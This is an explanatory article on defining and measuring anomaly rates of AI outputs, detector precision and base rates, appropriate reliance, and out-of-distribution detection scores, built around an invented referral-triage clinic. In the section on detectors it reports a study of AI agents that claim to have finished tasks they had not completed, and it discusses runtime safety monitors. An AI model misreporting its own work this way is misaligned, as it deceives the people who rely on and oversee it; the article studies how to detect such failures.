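# Anomaly rates of AI outputs: how they are defined, measured, reported to users and used in decisions to rely

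## What a user needs to know about an AI system's anomalies

An AI system's anomaly rate is the share of its outputs that meet a stated definition of anomalous, measured over a stated population of uses. An output may count as anomalous because it is wrong, because the input was outside what the system can handle, or because the system broke a rule of conduct, for instance by claiming to have done work it had not done. The term applies both to classifiers, which sort each input into one of a fixed set of categories, and to language models, which write text in reply to a request.

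Most people who need an AI system's anomaly rate need it to decide whether to accept, check or reject the system's recommendations. Checking takes time, but acting on a bad recommendation is usually worse. How long checking takes depends heavily on the work. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on the use of AI in regulated firms, finds that when a tool extracts fields from a document, a reviewer can confirm the result far faster than she could produce it, so the tool is worth using even if she reviews everything. In judgement-heavy work, according to the same paper, checking takes nearly as long as deciding, so the tool is not worth using. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), on measuring the time that AI saves, argues that a worker should stop checking only when the error rate is below a threshold, which is lower when the stakes are higher.

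The running example is an invented clinic. Family doctors send it referral letters, and a software tool reads each letter and recommends whether to treat the patient as urgent or routine. The tool makes 10,000 recommendations and gets 200 wrong, marking some urgent patients as routine and some routine patients as urgent. A clinician sees each recommendation and can accept it or read the letter herself.

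The clinic is fictional, but real rheumatology clinics also have to sort referral letters. *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals* describes how a consultant or senior registrar usually does this by hand, which takes time away from patients. The conditions range from giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can threaten sight, to degenerative conditions that can safely wait months. Delays in assessing early inflammatory arthritis are associated with worse joints in the long run. *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis* (2026), on computer triage of outpatient referrals, also lists growing backlogs worldwide and variability in clinicians' judgement as reasons clinics want help.

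### Two questions

A clinician using an AI tool wants to know how often it goes wrong overall and whether the recommendation on her screen is wrong. These two questions call for different evidence.

The overall error rate is 200 out of 10,000, or 2%. That figure helps the clinic decide whether to use the tool at all, how many staff to assign to checking, and how much harm to expect in a year. It is much less useful for judging the recommendation on a particular letter. If the clinician knows nothing else, 2% is a fair estimate of the chance that the recommendation is wrong, but she usually knows more. The letter may be half illegible or concern a disease that the tool rarely processes, and almost all of the 200 errors could be in letters like that. The chance of error would then be far above 2% for such a letter and well below 2% for an ordinary one.

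*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) tested a system that answers medical questions from the guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. Experts reviewed 100 claims that an automatic verifier had accepted. After weighting the sample to match all accepted claims, the study estimated that 3.2% were wrong. Among the claims that a second automatic judge had disputed, the experts found 27.3% wrong, compared with 2.2% of claims drawn at random. A doctor who applied the overall rate to a disputed claim would have estimated the risk of error at about an eighth of the measured rate. That ratio is uncertain because the experts found only five errors in the whole sample.

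A buyer who compares only overall rates can even end up choosing the less useful tool. Suppose a rival product errs on 4% of letters, but only on letters that a clerk can recognise at a glance. The clinic might well prefer it to a tool that errs on 2% of letters with no indication of which ones. *The Checking Problem* similarly argues that, in purchasing, every pilot reports accuracy but almost none reports whether a reviewer can detect the errors, although this helps determine how much review the tool needs.

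A general notice that an AI system can make mistakes does not help a user judge a particular output. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, a review of how people handle false answers from organisations' chatbots, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) observe that such notices do not specify which responses need checking. A confidence score is a number attached to one output and meant to give the chance that the output is right. It does help the user judge that output if it is calibrated, meaning that outputs scored at 80% are right 80% of the time.

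### Numerator, denominator and population

An anomaly rate is the number of cases that meet the definition of anomalous divided by the number of cases examined. A case may be an output, a claim, a conversation or a whole task. The population of uses is the set of people, requests and circumstances from which the cases came. Anyone who publishes a rate has chosen a definition, a type of case and a population of uses, whether or not the publication mentions them.

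The choice of denominator alone can greatly change an anomaly rate. Suppose an assistant holds 100 conversations, two for each of 50 tasks. Each conversation contains four answers, and each answer contains five factual claims. Graders, the people or models that label outputs, find 20 false claims. These appear in 16 answers, across 10 conversations and 8 tasks, so the rate is 1% of claims, 4% of answers, 10% of conversations or 16% of tasks.

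| Unit | With a false claim | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Answers | 16 | 400 | 4% |
| Conversations | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| Tasks | 8 | 50 | 16% |

All four figures are correct and describe the same 20 failures. How much they differ depends on how the failures are clustered. If every claim in one conversation had been false and every other claim true, the rate would have been 1% for claims, answers and conversations. If false claims had occurred independently of one another, the chance that a conversation of *n* claims contained at least one would be 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, where *p* is the share of claims that are false. That chance is about 18% when *p* is 1% and *n* is 20.

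Real systems show gaps at least this wide. *AgenticFinBench* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI agents, each a language model paired with a program that gives it tools, on 230 financial questions. It counted a claim as a hallucination if the agent's own record of its work did not support it and outside evidence refuted it. Depending on the agent, 0.03% to 2.38% of claims were hallucinations, but 0.9% to 47.0% of responses contained at least one. A user who acts on a whole response needs to know the rate per response.

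A change of denominator can also reverse a ranking. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli, 2026) compares eight systems that look up passages of law before answering. Two of them used the same search method, one with OpenAI's GPT-4 and the other with a small Llama 3 model from Meta, both now old models. On 149 questions about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, the GPT-4 system had a lower claim rate (2.9% against 4.6%) but a slightly higher answer rate (30.9% against 29.5%). The two systems made almost the same number of bad claims, 63 and 67, but the GPT-4 system wrote longer answers, with about 13.5 claims each against 10.6, so its bad claims were a smaller share of the total. They appeared in 46 of its answers, against 44 for the Llama system. A difference of two answers in 149 is no reason to prefer either system, but a reader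 who saw only the claim rates would have thought the GPT-4 system much safer.

A user also needs to know what the numerator counts. Das and colleagues ordinarily counted any claim the evidence did not support as a hallucination, and separately reported a strict rate that counted only claims the evidence contradicted. For one system built on GPT-5, the share of GDPR answers with a hallucination fell from 36.2% on the ordinary definition to 5.3% on the strict one. The size of that drop may be unreliable, because for several other systems the strict rate was higher than the ordinary one, which should be impossible if the strict count is a subset of the ordinary count. The definition also matters outside legal systems. If Zhou and colleagues had counted every claim without support in the agent's record as a hallucination, 43% to 91% of the claims labelled hallucinations would have been true,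 depending on the agent.

Published anomaly rates sometimes differ in both numerator and denominator. OpenAI's 2025 chart *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)* gives the share of claims that are incorrect and the share of responses with at least one *major* incorrect claim. o3 did slightly better than GPT-4o on the first measure (12.7% against 12.9%) but worse on the second (22.0% against 20.6%).

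Users also need to know what population a rate was measured on. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied a model release, contains rates from very different populations. For one set of tests, the company gathered conversations that its existing models were handling badly, and it warns that the resulting error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". For another, it took ordinary ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 conversation turns would break its harassment policy. This estimate is unusually complete because it has a defined numerator (replies that a grader would mark as breaking a named policy), denominator (conversation turns) and population (text conversations of users who let OpenAI use their data to improve models).

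For the invented clinic, the 2% is the share of all recommendations that were wrong, for the letters this clinic received in this period. If the clinic begins to accept children, the figure may no longer hold. Borrowing a rate from a test on other material would be just as risky. *Can large language models accurately triage oculoplastic referrals?* (2026), by Paris, Agarwal and colleagues, compared the urgency that five language models assigned to 100 hypothetical referrals for eyelid and eye-socket conditions with expert triage. The researchers wrote the cases to cover a broad range of conditions. A working clinic receives real letters, which may well describe the same few complaints repeatedly.

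### Detectors and base rates

An overall anomaly rate does not show which cases are bad, so many systems come with a detector that scores each input or output and flags those whose score lies beyond a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes one that scores a language model's text as the model produces it and raises an alarm if the safety score drops below the threshold. Such a monitor can miss unsafe text or flag safe text. Setting the threshold higher reduces misses but increases false alarms.

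Two numbers describe how a detector behaves. The detection rate is the share of truly anomalous cases that it flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of normal cases that it flags. But a person looking at a flag wants to know how likely it is to be right. This is the flag precision, the share of flagged cases that are truly anomalous. It depends on the base rate, which is the share of all cases, flagged or not, that are anomalous.

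*Who Wrote This?* (2026) gives the example of software that claims to recognise essays written by AI. Suppose its detection rate is 95%, its false alarm rate is 5%, and AI wrote 1% of the essays. Out of 10,000 essays, AI wrote 100, of which the detector flags 95, and people wrote 9,900, of which it flags 495. Only 95 of the 590 flags are right, about 16%. If AI had written half of the essays, the same detector would raise 4,750 correct flags and 250 false ones, so 95% of its flags would be right.

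The same thing happens with AI agents. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested a detector for false successes, runs in which an agent reports that it has finished a task when it has not. Flagging the most suspicious 10% of runs caught 72% of the false successes, and half of the flags were false alarms. In 1,000 runs, the detector would raise 100 flags, and 50 would be correct. Those 50 would be 72% of all false successes, so there would be about 69 in total, a base rate of 7%. The other 50 flags would fall on the remaining 930 or so runs, a false alarm rate of about 5%. A user told only that half of the flags are wrong will form a very different opinion of the detector from a user told only that its false alarm rate is about 5%.

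### Relying on the advice

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is observable behaviour. For example, a clinician may distrust an AI tool and still have to use it.

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Overreliance is accepting wrong advice, and underreliance is rejecting right advice. In the clinic, a clinician overrelies when she accepts a mistaken "routine" and underrelies when she overrules a correct "urgent". Doubt alone does not determine which of these happens because, as Blanchard and colleagues point out, a person may suspect an answer and still rely on it, or check it and miss the error.

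Reliance is harder to measure than the definitions suggest. If the clinician accepts a correct recommendation, she may have judged it well or may have reached the same view on her own. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore record a person's decision both before and after the advice.

A deeper difficulty is that the definitions judge each decision by its outcome. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft research synthesis, repeat an example from Fok and Weld. A person is right 60% of the time on a task, and an AI system is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the system, which is wrong this time. Judged by outcome, the person overrelied, even though following the system was the right choice given what they could reasonably have expected. Passi and colleagues think judging decisions by reasonable expectations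 may suit generative AI better, partly because its outputs are often partly right and partly wrong.

The clinic's numbers are less lopsided, but the same puzzle arises. A clinician who accepts all 10,000 recommendations overrelies 200 times and never underrelies. Whether she was foolish depends on how much effort checking would have taken, how much the errors harmed patients, and whether anything distinguished those 200 letters beforehand.

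## What counts as an anomalous output

The clinic's 2% is the rate of wrong recommendations. A researcher who studies anomaly detection might instead count letters unlike those the tool was trained on, and get a very different figure from the same 10,000 letters. People use "anomalous" for at least four things: an input from a different distribution than the training data, an input or output that is statistically rare, an output that is wrong, and an output that breaks a rule of conduct. A single case can fit all four meanings or any one of them alone.

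### Inputs from another distribution

An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the system's training data. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines the in-distribution set as every input drawn from the same distribution as the training sample, and all other inputs as OOD. This definition does not depend on the model, so two models with the same training data have the same OOD inputs, however much their answers differ.

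A data distribution can change in two main ways. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes data by the joint distribution P(*X*, *Y*) of inputs *X* and labels *Y*. Under covariate shift, P(*X*) changes but the old labels still apply, as when a system trained on daytime photographs of dogs is given one taken at night. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds the condition that the distribution of labels for a given input stays the same. Under semantic shift, inputs belong to classes that the model does not have. A classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog", for example, must mislabel an aeroplane.

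Whether a shift is covariate or semantic depends on the labels as well as the input. Suppose the clinic's tool receives a letter about a disease that was absent from its training data. The patient is still either urgent or routine, so this is covariate shift, and the tool may well classify the letter correctly. If the tool had to name the disease, the same letter would be a case of semantic shift, because none of the tool's labels would be correct. For the triage tool, an invoice would be a case of semantic shift, because neither "urgent" nor "routine" applies to it.

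Researchers disagree about whether covariate shift should count as OOD. According to Yang and colleagues, most work on OOD detection looks only for semantic shift, because people usually want a model to cope with changed conditions. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, accordingly treats a blurry photograph of a dog as in-distribution, since "dog" is still one of the labels. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's formal definition. Roughly, that definition classes a distribution as OOD if nearly all its probability lies where a reference distribution has practically none. Blurry photographs of dogs meet it if the reference distribution never produces blurry photographs.

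Yang and colleagues make an exception for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where developers may want a model to refuse anything that deviates from its training data. They also mention a broader definition, which counts an input as OOD if the model cannot generalise to it or is not meant to, so the boundary is partly a design decision.

### Rare inputs and outputs

An input or output is statistically rare if its probability under a stated distribution is low. A rare input need not indicate any shift. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) points out that outliers may come from sparse parts of the training distribution. If a disease accounts for one referral in 5,000, about two letters in 10,000 should be about it even when nothing has changed. OOD inputs can also be common. If the clinic began to accept children and they made up half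 its patients, letters about children would be OOD but not rare.

Low probability is also an imperfect guide to what is unusual. Suppose a letter contains 100 independent details, each of which has a usual value with probability 60% and an unusual value with probability 40%. The most probable letter has the usual value for every detail, and is about 11 million times as probable as any particular letter with 60 usual details and 40 unusual ones. Yet nearly all letters would have about 60 usual details, so one with 100 would look very odd. Li and colleagues draw the same distinction between density and typicality, and add that typicality has several definitions and the choice among them can be arbitrary.

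A rare output is not necessarily faulty either. Yang and colleagues note that novelty detection researchers usually value novel inputs as something to learn from, while anomaly detection researchers tend to see them as erroneous, fraudulent or malicious.

### Wrong outputs and unwanted behaviour

To define wrong outputs, Guérin and colleagues start from the model *f* itself. Its scope is the set of inputs that it answers correctly:

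*D*_f = { *x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*) }

Any input outside this set is out-of-model-scope. Retraining or replacing the model changes the scope even if the training data stay the same. Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, likewise proposed detecting the examples that the deployed model cannot predict correctly, whatever the cause. *TrustLoRA* (2025) uses the term "failure detection" for a similar task, in which the system should accept only correctly classified inputs from known classes.

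The formula assumes that each input has one true answer. That is reasonable for triage if experts agree on which patients are urgent. But a prompt to a language model can have many acceptable replies, and a reply can be partly right, so a grader has to decide whether it is good enough. Graders with different standards would give the same model different scopes.

Unwanted behaviour is an output that breaks a stated rule of conduct, even if no fact in it is false. Suppose the clinic's tool correctly marks a patient as urgent but also names another patient who has the same disease. Every statement is true, but the output breaks the clinic's confidentiality rule. OpenAI's estimate of how often replies would break its harassment policy is a rate of this kind. To count unwanted behaviour, a grader needs the rules and sometimes a record of what the system did, because the text alone may not show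 whether a tool ran the checks it reported.

### Four hard cases

Guérin and colleagues tested ResNet-34, an image-classifying network, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The network was 93.7% accurate on the original test images, but its accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% when the researchers brightened them by factors of 2, 3 and 4. It still labelled one photograph of a cat "cat" at the highest brightness. Most people would call that image out-of-distribution (OOD), but it is within the model's scope because the model labelled it correctly. The network also labelled an unaltered test photograph of a frog "ship", which puts that image outside the model's scope even though it is in-distribution.

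The other two cases are a correct diagnosis of a rare disease and a citation that a language model invented. The table is based on the assumptions that the training data included the disease and that the model invented the citation in reply to an everyday request.

| Case | OOD input? | Statistically rare? | Wrong? | Unwanted behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightened cat labelled "cat" | Yes, if brightening counts as a shift | Yes, among the training images | No | No |
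| Ordinary frog labelled "ship" | No | No | Yes | No |
| Correct diagnosis of a rare disease | No | Yes | No | No |
| Fluent invented citation | No | No | Yes | Yes, if a rule forbids inventing sources |

The invented citation is the most troublesome for a user. The request is familiar, and the model may give the text a high probability because it follows the pattern of many real citations. A detector that looks for unusual inputs or improbable wording is therefore unlikely to flag it. The same detector could easily flag the rare diagnosis, even though it is correct and the patient badly needs the clinician to believe it.

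### Judging monitors by the errors they catch

A runtime monitor is a component that screens inputs while a system is in use and rejects those it scores as unsafe. Guérin and colleagues argue that researchers have been testing monitors against the wrong target. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A monitor's purpose is to stop wrong predictions before they do harm.
2. OOD detection is a substitute for that task. It rests on the belief that a model does well on inputs like its training data and badly on others.
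3. The in-distribution set has no clear boundary, so anyone who builds an OOD test must choose one subjectively.
4. Even a clear boundary would not separate right predictions from wrong ones, because models get some OOD inputs right and some in-distribution inputs wrong.
5. With a labelled dataset, researchers can run the model and see which predictions are wrong, so they do not need a substitute.
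6. Researchers should therefore judge monitors by the errors they catch.

The network still gets four in five of the photographs right when they are brightened by a factor of 2, and the definition of OOD does not settle whether those images are in or out of distribution. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (Valentin, 2022) gives another example, in which a model estimates an aircraft's position from pictures of the runway and one picture has an eagle in the corner. No training picture contained an eagle, so this one could not have come from the training distribution, yet the model ought to do perfectly well on it. Valentin argues that it is often extremely hard to define when a picture is "close enough" to the training data, especially in terms of pixels.

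OOD inputs and errors do not always coincide. A monitor makes the system less available when it rejects OOD inputs the model would have got right, and less safe when it accepts in-distribution inputs the model gets wrong. Existing detectors already have the first problem. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that none of seven OOD detectors could reject a large share of images from new classes without also rejecting a large share of correctly classified images with covariate shift.

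### What a perfect OOD detector misses

To test their argument, Guérin and colleagues used three standard image sets as in-distribution data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. They paired each with nine out-of-distribution (OOD) sets. Three contained images from new classes, three had covariate shift (brightening, blurring or pixelation), and three contained adversarial attacks, which are tiny alterations designed to make a network fail. Testing the resulting 27 OOD datasets with two network architectures, ResNet and DenseNet, gave 54 scenarios.

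They first asked how many errors a perfect OOD detector would catch. They simulated one by flagging exactly the images they knew were OOD, then measured its recall (detection rate) and precision (flag precision), counting the network's errors as the anomalies. On new classes, precision was always 1, since a network cannot be right about a class it lacks. The median recall over the 18 experiments with new classes was below 0.93, so in at least half of them the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the errors. Recall was worse for covariate shifts and adversarial attacks, and precision dropped substantially because the network still classified many of the altered images correctly.

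Based on the accuracies on brightened photographs, the network would get roughly 630 of 10,000 original images wrong, and 4,480 of 10,000 copies brightened by a factor of 3. A perfect OOD detector would flag all the copies and so catch 4,480 of the 5,110 errors, a recall of 88%. Its precision would be only 45%, because the network would be right about the other 5,520 copies.

Even these figures overstate how well OOD detection would work as a safeguard in everyday use, because recall depends on the share of OOD inputs in the test. Suppose a share π of inputs comes from new classes and the model errs on a share *e* of the rest. A perfect OOD detector then catches π / (π + (1 − π)*e*) of all errors. With *e* at 6.3%, that is 94% if half of the inputs come from new classes, but only 14% if 1% do. A system that mostly receives familiar inputs will make most of its errors on them, and an OOD detector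 is designed not to flag those inputs.

Guérin and colleagues next compared six real monitors, two of which use the network's internal features and four its output scores. The results of the pairwise comparisons depended on whether the target was OOD inputs or errors. For example, Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall on errors but not on OOD inputs. A developer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore end up with one that catches fewer errors.

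Developers usually fit a monitor to all the training data, as examples of safe inputs, even though the network misclassifies some of those data. Following the definition of scope, the researchers removed the misclassified examples before fitting Outside-the-Box. Mean recall rose from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but statistically clear gain, while mean precision stayed at about 0.68.

The experiments are good evidence that the two targets can differ, but weaker evidence about how well any monitor would work in deployment. All the networks classified small images. For each of the five monitors that need a threshold, the researchers chose the threshold that gave the best balance of precision and recall, which requires labels that someone running a live system would not have.

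### Objections

The lack of labels is also the most obvious objection to the whole argument. An OOD detector needs only the letter, but the clinic does not learn the right answer for a letter unless a clinician reads it or it becomes clear from what later happens to the patient. However, Guérin and colleagues' claim is about how to evaluate monitors, which developers can do on data that already have labels. Fitting their monitors also requires only the training data, not labels from live use. The objection is stronger when the labelled test data do not resemble the inputs the system will receive in use. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD inputs in tests of error detection, which they say researchers rarely do.

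A second objection is that novelty can matter before anyone knows of an error. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that a vision system needs one detector to flag an unknown category, such as a bicycle, and another to flag deployment at night, when the categories are familiar but performance may well degrade. Suppose the clinic's tool receives its first 20 letters about children and gets them all right. A tool that gets one such letter in ten wrong would still have a 12% chance of a perfect score on 20. The clinic would want to know that these letters were new, but if a monitor flagged them all, a test based only on errors would count all 20 warnings as false alarms. This objection seems right, and it limits the argument, because catching errors is the main purpose of a monitor but need not be the only one.

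Guérin and colleagues offer a less ambiguous definition of OOD: a set of inputs is OOD for a model if the model's accuracy on that set falls below a threshold the user has chosen. The photographs brightened by a factor of 2 are in-distribution with a threshold of 80% but OOD with a threshold of 85%. However, the definition applies only to sets, and a single input can belong to sets with very different accuracies. The brightest cat belongs to the set of images brightened by a factor of 4, on which accuracy is 37.9%, and also to the set of brightened images that the network gets right, on which accuracy is 100%. Guérin and colleagues accept this limitation and suggest that the definition could help detect a decline in performance over time. The clinic's manager could apply it to a month of letters, but it would not help a clinician judge a single letter.

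Valentin's definition applies to single inputs. It is based on whether developers could rely on the model if they retrained it with a different random seed or different settings. An input is in-distribution if a true answer exists, the retrained models' estimates of their own uncertainty are reliable, and their predictions are close to one another. The runway with the eagle would be in-distribution if the retrained models agreed on the aircraft's position and their uncertainty estimates were reliable. A picture of a cat would be out-of-distribution because it has no runway position to estimate. Valentin acknowledges a weakness in the definition, which is that models with a similar structure can agree with one another far from their training data and all be wrong.

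### OOD inputs for language models

All these definitions are harder to apply to a language model. A researcher can look through 50,000 labelled photographs, but not through training data that the developer has not disclosed. Disclosure would not solve this, because the data are so broad that, according to *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026), the boundary between in- and out-of-distribution has become blurry. Semantic shift is also hard to define for a model that writes free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of classes.

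One response is to call an input OOD if it differs recognisably from what the model has probably seen. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, lists changes of language, domain and task. It reports that language models tolerate mild shifts fairly well but can degrade abruptly on a different language or highly specialised jargon. It also describes concept drift, in which the right answer changes while the input stays the same, as when a negative word becomes slang for something good. The clinic would have the same problem if new guidance made a routine condition urgent, because the tool would go wrong on letters identical to those in its training data.

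Testers who take this approach are often guessing about the training data. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests for language models, measures robustness to OOD inputs with 9,592 sentences, using versions in which words are substituted or the sentence is paraphrased in another style. It assumes that these versions fall outside the training distribution, which is hard to verify for a model trained on a large part of the web. Researchers can check this when the training data are open. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that process both images and text, measured the overlap between its test material and the training data of open models. It concluded with 95% confidence that the overlap was at most 5% for at least 90% of such models.

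Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small language model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by GPT-4. The stories should contain no typos, so a typo is out-of-distribution (OOD) for that model by construction. The researchers examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the activity down into separate features. When every word contained a typo, the model activated nearly 30% more features than on clean text. They propose extending OOD from the input to the model's internal processing, so that an input counts as OOD if it produces activity that the autoencoder needs unusually many features to describe or cannot reconstruct well.

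They also put typos into questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. With typos in only 5% of the words, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 82.1% to 74.9% for GPT-4o mini and from 91.3% to 86.5% for GPT-5-thinking-nano. All three are small models that newer ones have since overtaken. GPT-5-thinking-nano lost accuracy even though most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typo. Suresh and colleagues describe these typos as OOD too, but that is much less certain than for the small model discussed earlier, because the web is full of typing errors and all three models have probably processed many of them. The experiment shows that small changes to the input caused errors, and a user can act on that finding without knowing whether the changed questions were OOD.

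### Definitions for users and for developers

For a user deciding whether to accept an output, the most useful measure is the rate of wrong outputs, plus the rate of unwanted behaviour where conduct matters. If the clinic counted out-of-distribution letters instead, the rate would include letters the tool handled well and leave out ordinary letters it got wrong.

Novelty still matters to the user because it affects whether a published rate applies to her case. The relevant reference distribution is the population of uses on which the rate was measured. Zhang and colleagues' definition allows this, since it requires only some reference distribution, which need not be the training data. If the clinic measured its 2% rate on letters about adults, the figure does not cover children, even if the developer trained the tool on a million letters about them. The clinic can make this comparison even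 for a language model with secret training data, because it has its own letters.

A developer needs to know the kind of shift as well as the number of errors, because different causes need different repairs. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* notes that the right response to an OOD input may be to remove noise from it, discard it or retrain the model. If most of the clinic's 200 errors came from badly scanned letters, the developer could clean up the scans or train the model on more bad scans. If they came from letters meant for another department, the developer would need to add a third answer, "neither". If they came from clear, ordinary letters, the developer would need to improve the model or check the training labels.

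## How out-of-distribution detectors work and where they fail

Most out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors follow the same procedure. A developer chooses a formula that turns each input into a single number, a score that should be higher for stranger inputs. She computes the scores of some in-distribution inputs that she kept out of training, and sets a threshold that most of them, usually 95%, stay below. In use, the detector flags every input whose score reaches the threshold. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, where *S* is the score and λ the threshold, the detector is

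*G*(*x*) = OOD if *S*(*x*) ≥ λ, otherwise in-distribution

The clinic could do this with 1,000 ordinary referral letters. It would score them all, set the threshold just above the 950th lowest score, and expect the detector to flag about 5% of ordinary letters from then on. It would not need any strange letters, which helps because nobody can collect them all in advance. But this fixes only the false alarm rate. How many strange letters the detector catches depends on whether they score higher than ordinary ones.

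### AUROC and the false alarm rate at 95% detection

To grade a detector, researchers take a second dataset and treat everything in it as OOD. They usually report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the detection rate against the false alarm rate as the threshold moves. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD input scores higher than a randomly chosen in-distribution one. Suppose three in-distribution letters score 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD invoices score 3 and 5. The invoice scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. It would be 50% for random scores and 100% for perfect separation.

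A detector in use has only one threshold, so papers also report FPR@95, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate. The term has two meanings, depending on which inputs count as positives. Zhang and colleagues count OOD inputs as positives, so their FPR@95 is the false alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of ordinary inputs the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of OOD inputs. Li and colleagues count ordinary inputs as positives, so their FPR@95 is the miss rate at 5% false alarms, which is the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when it accepts 95% of ordinary ones. The clinic could set a threshold for 5% false alarms using only ordinary letters, but it would need a supply of strange letters to set one for 95% detection.

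None of these figures gives the flag precision, the share of flagged inputs that are actually OOD, because precision also depends on the base rate of OOD inputs. AUROC does not vary with the base rate, and *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) treats the base rate in deployment as unknown.

### Four scores

A neural network classifier first turns each input into a list of numbers called features. It then combines the features into one number per class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Detectors compute their scores from the logits, the features or both.

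The oldest of the four main scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed in 2016. If the logits are *z*₁, *z*₂ and so on, it is the probability of the most probable class:

MSP(*x*) = maxⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ)

The detector flags inputs with a low maximum softmax probability (MSP), which is the probability the model assigns to its top prediction, on the theory that the model will be less confident about inputs unlike its training data.

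Strange inputs can still get high confidence. Suppose the hospital has another tool that sends letters to rheumatology, cardiology or dermatology. An ordinary rheumatology letter gets logits of 8, 3 and 2. An invoice for wrist splints gets 5, 0 and −1, so there is less evidence for every department. The exponentials of the invoice's logits are 148.4, 1 and 0.4, which add up to 149.8, so its MSP is 148.4 / 149.8, or 99.1%. The ordinary letter's MSP is also 99.1%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits, which are the same for both documents.

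The energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020, keeps the information that softmax discards. In its simplest form, it is

*E*(*x*) = −log Σᵢ exp(*z*ᵢ)

and the detector flags inputs with high energy. The letter's energy is −8.0 and the invoice's is −5.0, so a threshold of −6.5 would separate them. But if the word "wrist" appeared often enough for the invoice to get logits of 8, 3 and 2 as well, the energy score would fail too.

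Other detectors measure distances between features. Lee and colleagues used the Mahalanobis distance for this in 2018. If *h* is the input's list of features, μⱼ the average for training examples of class *j*, and *C* the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and how they vary together, the score is

*M*(*x*) = minⱼ (*h* − μⱼ)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*h* − μⱼ)

The Mahalanobis score is an input's squared distance to the nearest class average, with each direction scaled by how much ordinary inputs vary in it. Suppose two uncorrelated features have variances of 4 and 0.25. An input 2 units from the average along the first feature scores 2²/4 = 1, but an input 2 units away along the second scores 2²/0.25 = 16, because ordinary inputs are rarely that far from the average in that direction.

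The Mahalanobis score treats each class as a single cloud of points. The nearest-neighbour score, from Sun and colleagues in 2022, does not. It is the distance from the input's features to those of the *k*-th closest training example:

*r*ₖ(*x*) = ‖*h* − *h*₍ₖ₎‖

With *k* = 1, a single unusual letter in the training data could make a similar one look ordinary, so developers usually choose a larger *k*. Zhang and colleagues found that nearest-neighbour search was among the methods that could add far more to a network's running time than MSP, which added almost nothing. They also warn that storing features of the training examples makes the system vulnerable to privacy attacks, which would matter to a clinic whose training examples are patients' letters.

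Zhang and colleagues compared all four in 2023. The table gives AUROCs for two networks, one trained on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs, and one on ImageNet-1k, which has photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Score | CIFAR-10, near OOD | CIFAR-10, far OOD | ImageNet, near OOD | ImageNet, far OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
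| Mahalanobis | 84.2% | 89.7% | 55.4% | 74.3% |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% | 71.1% | 90.2% |

"Near" OOD images resemble the training classes more than "far" ones do. But for ImageNet, the researchers sorted the test sets by how badly detectors did on them, which partly accounts for the gap between near and far results. The detectors' rankings are more informative. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of the four detectors on CIFAR-10, but clearly worse than MSP on the near ImageNet sets.

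The same study also added blurred, restyled and resampled photographs of the familiar classes to the ordinary test images. The AUROC of MSP on ImageNet fell from 76.0% to 60.8% for near OOD and from 85.2% to 72.3% for far OOD. If a clinic bought a new scanner, its detector might flag ordinary letters.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

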